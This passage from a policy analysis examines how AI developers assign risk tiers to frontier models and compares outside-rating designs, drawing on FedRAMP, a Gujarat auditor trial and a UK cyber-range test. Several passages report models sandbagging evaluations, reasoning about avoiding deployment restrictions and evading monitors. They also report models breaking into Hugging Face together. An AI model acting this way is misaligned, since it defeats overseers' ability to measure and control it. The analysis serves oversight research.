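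| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Relied on the earlier model's evaluation | No new assessment published at release | Leaving an old rating in place | Some additional testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Placed it below the AI research threshold | Evidence was too thin | Favoring the lower tier, then redefining it | A report on sabotage risk |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, July 2026 | Rated neither Critical | The break-in fit the definition of Critical | Favoring the lower tier | Some paused training, one model deactivated |
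| Astra, September 2026 | Rated it Critical | None about the tier | None | Delayed work, more monitoring, restricted access |

### What the disputes are about

Of these disputes, only the complaints about Claude Opus 4.6 and the Hugging Face models are about whether a model was put in the wrong tier, and the evidence that those ratings were wrong is incomplete. Critics accepted OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex but objected to the missing safeguards. Google's critics objected that it hadn't published a new assessment, and the later one supported the old tier. xAI openly reported a score above its limit, then argued that the limit didn't matter for a coding model.

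No public evidence shows a company secretly recording a lower tier after a test clearly placed the model in a higher one. But in every dispute, the company interpreted its own policy in a way that let it release a model sooner or do less. Strategic under-classification would produce this pattern, although watchdogs also have little reason to publicize cases where a company reads its rules too strictly. The precautionary ratings partly balance this picture, since they show that OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes choose the higher tier when in doubt.

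Auditors who checked only each model's risk tier would therefore miss most of the problems. They would also need to check whether the company had tested the current version, followed the policy as it stood before the release, and installed the safeguards.

### How a false tier could escape notice

Critics depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. They were able to criticize xAI because it disclosed both its limit and its score. A company that published only "below the threshold" would have been much harder to criticize, even if its model had scored worse. Before the break-in, outsiders could hardly question the tier of OpenAI's unreleased model, because they did not know what it could do.

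Vague thresholds also make a company's ratings hard to disprove. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies with 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that the companies' thresholds often lacked measurable conditions. If a policy doesn't define "many" systems or a "hardened" target, an outsider can question a rating but will struggle to show that it is false.

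A model just below a threshold may attract no attention. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex, the predecessor of GPT-5.3-Codex, did not reach the High tier in cybersecurity because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI's consistency test, CVE-Bench, had 34 challenges, and each model attempted every challenge three times. The older model succeeded 87 percent of the time and the newer one 90 percent. If that test decided the rating, the two models were placed in different tiers because of about three successes out of 102 attempts, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The newer model's much better results on simulated attacks make the different ratings more plausible, but some of those simulations were new.

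OpenAI's rule also makes it easier to miss a dangerous model. OpenAI considers a model for High only if it does well on all three hacking tests, which makes sense if a serious attack requires all three skills. But if each test has an independent 10 percent chance of missing a skill the model has, a model with all three skills has a 27 percent chance of failing at least one test. One failure keeps it in the lower tier unless other evidence persuades OpenAI to overrule the scores.

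Sometimes a model may hide what it can do. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex for deceptive behavior and found that it occasionally underperformed on purpose when answering questions about subjects such as biology. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. According to OpenAI, Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. OpenAI counts a refusal to answer a biology question as a success, so that a cautious model doesn't look less capable than it is, but this doesn't help when a model deliberately gives a wrong answer. The company could then assign a tier that is too low even if everyone involved wanted the right one.

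Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid releases and high computing costs are straining evaluators while models' abilities become harder to measure. A perfect score, like Astra's on ExploitBench, doesn't measure how far the model's ability extends beyond the test, and rushed evaluators have less time to build a harder one.

Nobody has proven that a lab rated a model too low, but this is only weak evidence that no lab has done so. Suppose outsiders examined seven ratings, all of them too low, and had a 25 percent chance of proving each one wrong from published material. They would still fail to prove any of them wrong about 13 percent of the time.

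## Whether outsiders would set the tier more accurately

Critics who work from published documents can rarely prove that a rating is wrong. An outsider with access to the model and the power to reject a rating might do better, but that depends on who chooses the outsider and who pays. Economists tested the effect of such arrangements in India with a randomized trial of pollution auditors, and the US government has used outside assessors for cloud software since 2011. The best evidence about AI is a British government test of OpenAI's Astra models from late 2026.

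### Four designs

The simplest design takes the decision away from the developer. The developer gives an official body its test results and access to the model before release. Officials or their contractors run more tests, choose the tier and explain why. Taxes or a levy on all developers cover the cost. A developer that disagrees can appeal to a panel or a court. The panel needs to be independent and publish its reasons. When owners of air traffic control systems persuaded a board set up by the FAA to drop 11 high ratings, the public could not tell whether the board was right.

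Accredited assessors would change current practice less. The developer tests its model and proposes a tier, as it does now. An assessor then reads the evidence, repeats some tests, adds others, and confirms the tier or refuses to. The developer normally chooses and pays the assessor, and takes any complaint to the body that accredits assessors. This system only works if the developer can't release the model without confirmation, or has some other reason to care about a refusal.

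A regulator could also reverse the burden of proof. Every new frontier model would start in a high tier, with that tier's safeguards, and the developer would have to persuade a reviewer to move it down. The developer would pay for the tests, since it wants the change. Anthropic's old policy put a similar burden on its staff, but the company itself judged whether they had met it. Developers sometimes take this precaution voluntarily. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons.

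The last design sets a minimum tier using something easy to measure, usually the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. The act thus puts the burden of justifying an exception on the developer, although it has only one tier above the ordinary one.

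| Design | Who tests | Who decides | Who usually pays | Where the developer can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official assignment | The official body, using the developer's results too | The official body | Taxpayers or a levy | An independent panel or a court |
| Accredited assessor | The developer, then the assessor | The developer proposes and the assessor confirms | The developer | The accrediting body |
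| High tier by default | The developer | A reviewer, whom the developer must persuade | The developer | The reviewer, with new evidence, then a court |
| Measurable trigger | Nobody needs to test; the developer counts operations | The law sets the minimum | The developer, at little cost | The regulator, by arguing for an exception |

A trigger is hard to dispute, but computing power is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later and 3.7 × 10^24 a year after that, well below the European line. Legislators would have to lower the line regularly, or dangerous models would fall below it. An advantage of the trigger over any test is that a developer can apply it before training begins. In *Risk Tiers*,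 Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend rating a system repeatedly, starting before the main training run with an estimate of what the model will be able to do.

Caputo and colleagues, summarizing a meeting of experts at Oxford, also distinguish assigning a tier from deciding where the tiers begin. They call the second a political question because it determines how much danger the public has to accept, and they note that governments have so far left it to the companies. An outside assessor who faithfully applies a company's lenient threshold will still confirm a lenient tier.

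### Licensed regulators and AVERI's auditors

Under the proposal that Gallagher cites, from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government would take back that political question by deciding what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license several private regulators, for-profit and nonprofit, that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of them. That regulator would write detailed requirements, monitor the company and have the power to fine it. The government would audit the private regulators and could suspend or revoke their licenses.

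A company may switch regulators, which could let it choose the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark answer, as they did in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), that regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because the license fixes the quality. They expect the competition to attract money and talent that a government agency could not. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such regulators would oversee.

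The answer works better for cars than for frontier AI. A government can count crashes and see within months that one regulator's clients have too many. With frontier AI, a private regulator that let every client rate its models too low might have a perfect record until the first catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. The government could instead test the regulators. Hadfield and Clark suggest that it might attack drones' software to see whether the regulator's methods hold up. Similarly, it could give each private regulator a model whose tier official testers had already worked out, and see whether the regulator reached the same one.

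The market would also be small. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks in late 2025. If three private regulators divided 12 equal clients evenly, a regulator would lose a quarter of its income if one client left. In practice the clients aren't equal, so losing the largest would reduce its income by much more. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a field needs enough business to support several regulators, and suggest capping each regulator's share of the market.

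The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, favors auditors who check companies but don't regulate them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would choose their own tests. They could examine the model's internals, training records, the minutes of safety decisions and how the company allocates its computing power, and they could interview staff. The company could correct factual errors but would have no say over the conclusions. Its board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

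AVERI grades audits on four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information and look at the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. An auditor at level 1 or 2 could therefore catch a company that had misread its own tests, but might miss one that had hidden a test.

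Brundage and colleagues want a public "auditor of auditors," modeled on the board that oversees US accounting firms, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would make auditors disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they had audited. They are less definite about pay, calling only for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Several of the paper's more than 40 authors belong to organizations that test AI models and would probably get some of the auditing work. Dean Ball, who opposed official standards, is also an author, although the paper says that no author necessarily agrees with all of it.

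### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied auditors' pay with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat had required outside audits since the 1990s. Each plant with a high potential to pollute hired a private auditor, who visited several times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and sent the readings to the regulator. The regulator could order a badly polluting plant to close, so an auditor who reported a serious violation could do the client great harm and would probably not be hired again the next year.

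The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting the plants choose, and a central fund paid every auditor the same fee, fixed in advance. Engineers later repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants, so auditors never knew which readings would be checked. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

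Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in a plant's smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did, so the auditors had missed at least 52 of every 59 violators, or 88 percent. Their false readings tended to be just below the limit, low enough to keep the client out of trouble but not so low as to be implausible.

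Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and were more truthful at the plants where someone other than the plant assigned, paid and checked them, so incompetence can't explain the difference. Pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the other plants, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up. They had a reason to do so because the regulator now knew who they were and could close them.

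The trial changed the assignment, the pay and the checking at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might not get the same results.

Auditors of AI models would find it harder than auditors in Gujarat to decide whether a threshold had been crossed. A particulate limit is a number, but OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether the model's help is "meaningful," which a repeat test can't settle. Re-checking the measurements should be easier, though, because smoke varies from day to day, while a saved copy of a model stays the same and a second team can give it the same tasks with the same tools.

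An AI version of the trial would need a fund that all developers pay into, a lottery to choose among qualified assessors, a fixed fee, and a second team to repeat a sample of tests. Developers could afford this. At $2 million per rating, 20 ratings a year would cost them $40 million in total, only a little more than the week's delay in the earlier example cost one company. Finding enough assessors for the lottery would be harder than raising the money.

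### Who picks and who pays in FedRAMP

The US government set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that each agency would not have to examine every cloud service from scratch. The program uses the same low, moderate and high impact levels that agencies use for their own systems, and its control baselines are built on NIST's.

The cloud company proposes the level for its service and documents its controls. It then chooses and pays an accredited assessor, called a third-party assessment organization, to test those controls. An official at a federal agency that wants to use the service reviews the results and decides whether to accept the risk. Other agencies can reuse the work, but each is still responsible for checking that the service's level is high enough for the information it plans to store there.

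The assessor mainly tests whether the controls work at the chosen level, so the choice of level is left largely to the seller and the agencies. In the FIPS 199 power plant example, a similar early judgment determined everything that followed. The payment arrangement also resembles the one that failed in Gujarat, though these assessors can lose their accreditation.

GAO, the congressional auditor, reviewed FedRAMP in December 2019. Fifteen of the 24 agencies it surveyed said they did not always use the program for their cloud services, and one reported using 90 services that had not gone through it. The four agencies GAO examined closely had not consistently completed key steps of the authorization process. A second review in January 2024 found that agencies were using the program much more. Companies and agencies gave widely varying estimates of what an authorization cost, some in the millions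 of dollars.

Neither review set out to check whether services were at the right level, so FedRAMP provides little evidence that paid assessors make ratings more or less accurate. It does show that customers will bypass a slow and expensive check if nobody stops them. A cloud company has some reason to seek a high authorization, because it can then sell to agencies with more sensitive data, whereas an AI company in a higher tier usually has to restrict its sales. FedRAMP's assessors therefore probably face less pressure over the level than an AI company's assessor would.

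### The UK institute's test of Astra

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models with much better access than most outsiders get. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. OpenAI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the institute could measure their abilities without refusals hiding them.

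*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises Britain on defending its networks, reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, this one contained no weak path for models to find.

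| Model | OpenAI's cybersecurity tier | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models were Critical. The results also fill a gap in OpenAI's own evidence. Its attacks on a browser and an operating system relate mainly to the part of its Critical definition about unknown flaws, while Zero Energy comes much closer to testing the part about new attack strategies. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

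GPT-6.2 Astra may be less reliable than its perfect record suggests, since a model with a true success rate of 80 percent would succeed in all 12 runs about 7 percent of the time. For the tier, that possibility matters much less than the test conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's defenders might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention defenders, so an official using it would have to decide whether an unguarded network counts as hardened.

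Sol's failures partly support OpenAI's decision to leave the model at High after the Hugging Face break-in. But Zero Energy is one network, and the break-in succeeded against a real company, although Sol had help from a stronger model.

OpenAI had already made the difficult decision on September 1, three months before the institute's results confirmed its rating. The successes on the range are hard to dispute, but the judgment that they amount to Critical would have been more independent if the institute had chosen a tier before learning OpenAI's. The agreement also doesn't show what the institute would have done if a developer had rated its model too low. The institute can publish a test result, but it can't change a tier.

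Another outside test gave less clear-cut results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared Astra with Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while Sol succeeded on 14 to 17 percent at each level. Neither model solved a challenge at the highest level, "Elite." On a separate set of multi-stage attacks, the average success rate was 27 percent for Sol and 59 percent for Astra. Astra is clearly better at hacking, but an assessor with only these figures could have argued for either tier. Giving outsiders access improves the measurements, but someone still has to decide where the Critical tier begins.

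Outsiders without access can't measure the model at all. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 comparison of 12 companies' policies, gave Anthropic the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54 percent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

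These scores measure how much each company has promised and how precisely, not whether a model is in the right tier. A company may test carefully despite a vague policy, or ignore a detailed one, as xAI did with its limit on dishonesty. Document reviewers are useful for catching changes to the rules, because they need only compare the old text with the new. But the study found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from backing away from a commitment without a log of changes.

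### Objections to outside rating

Developers know their models best, and an assessor who arrives for a week will miss things. This is a better reason to keep the developer's tests than to let the developer decide what the results mean. Outsiders also have knowledge of their own. Caputo and colleagues argue that a tier should reflect who might misuse a model and how well defended the targets are, and they want government AI institutes to supply that information. When the British institute designed Zero Energy, it could draw on national cybersecurity specialists whose expertise few developers could match.

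But expertise goes out of date quickly. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish a test range involving a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months on a much harder network, and two models beat it the first time they tried. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the new range "to hold for a lot longer." An official rater would need to keep building new tests before models made the old ones useless.

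Secrecy is a more manageable problem. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers. They suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive records on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An assessor could test a dangerous model on the developer's own computers without taking a copy. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave the British institute a version without cyber safeguards, so developers evidently accept some of this risk already. The public still wouldn't see the evidence and would have to trust the assessor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the assessor has less to gain from a low rating.

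A two-week review of every model would cost developers far more through delay than the tests themselves would cost. In the earlier example, a week's wait cost the developer about $32 million. Most of the time goes into building a test, however, and that can be done in advance. With the Zero Energy range already built, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from November 10 to 13, and 12 runs at the median price would cost about $2,000. If the institute had started building the range on the day OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical, it would have finished in January 2027, four months after the model's release. A regulator could also let a developer release a model under the higher tier's safeguards while the review continues. The developer would then lose some sales instead of all of them, and would have a reason to cooperate quickly.

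Outside assessors can also come to serve the companies they rate. The Gujarat auditors did so because the companies they audited hired them, and assigning auditors at random largely fixed the problem. An official body faces different pressures, since its staff may hope for jobs in the industry and its ministers may want a national company to win. The British institute depends largely on developers' voluntary cooperation, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop sharing models. A legal right of access would remove that threat. Publishing the assessor's ratings next to the developer's would also help, because a long run of perfect agreement should make readers suspicious of both.

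The last objection is that outsiders will rate models too high, because they are blamed for a disaster but don't profit from a release. They probably will, at least sometimes. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 10 belong in the higher tier.

| | Dangerous models rated too low | Safe models rated too high | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers decide | 4 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 6 |
| A cautious official decides | 1 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 19 |
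| The official decides, and appeals correct half of the high errors | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 10 |

The official makes three times as many mistakes as the developers. Without appeals, the official prevents 3 ratings that are too low but adds 16 that are too high, which is worthwhile if a low rating does more than about five times as much harm as a high one. With appeals, it only has to do a little over twice as much harm. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, a low rating is surely more than five times worse. The answer is less obvious for a model near the lower cybersecurity threshold, which defenders want as much as attackers do. Accuracy is therefore not quite the right standard for judging an outside rater. Appeals also have to be decided well, since a panel that gave in to every developer would bring the low ratings back.

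### Matching the design to the evasion

Different designs work against different ways of avoiding a higher tier.

| How a company avoids the cost | Strongest remedy | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the lower tier when the evidence is unclear | High tier by default | A reviewer outside the company |
| Dividing a system into parts that each rate low | Official or assessor who tests the whole product | Access to tools, partner models and internal uses |
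| Keeping an old rating after the model changes | Confirmation that expires | Notice of every significant update |
| Redefining the threshold | Thresholds written by an outside body | Power to reject the company's wording |
| Accepting the tier without adequate safeguards | Assessor who attacks the safeguards | Permission to test the version customers get |

Starting a model in the high tier guards well against favorable readings of unclear evidence, because unclear evidence leaves the model there. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees probably would not have been enough to move Claude Opus 4.6 out of a high tier if METR had judged whether the evidence was sufficient. But METR agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of the risk for its own reasons, so it might have approved a lower tier if given a better argument.

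An outside assessor who checks a developer's tier can miss the risk from models working together, because an assessor whose contract covers one model will test only that model. Brundage and colleagues warn against this and want auditors to examine the whole company, including the AI systems only its staff use. That wider view would have mattered in July, when two OpenAI models, which OpenAI rated separately, broke into Hugging Face together.

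To cover model updates, AVERI proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse once the assumptions behind them stop being true, with a new review after each major release or serious incident. Under such a rule, Google could not have relied on its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro for the new Deep Think until an auditor agreed that the evaluation still applied. A compute trigger can also help with updates if it counts later training along with the original run, as California's does.

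The assessor has to test safeguards separately from ability. The British institute's results don't measure Astra's protections, because the institute tested the model with them switched off. OpenAI reported in September that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of attempts to trick it into harmful hacking, up from 59 percent for Sol. An outside team could check that figure using its own tricks. The number of attempts matters in such tests. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that attackers who hide malicious instructions in the material a model reads succeed about half the time if they get ten tries.

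None of these remedies fully deals with a model that hides what it can do. Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI's testers pushed it to, and an outside assessor would see the same wrong answers as the developer. A high default tier offers some protection, because a reviewer can refuse to accept a poor score as proof of weakness. A compute trigger offers more, since the model can't change how much compute was used to train it.
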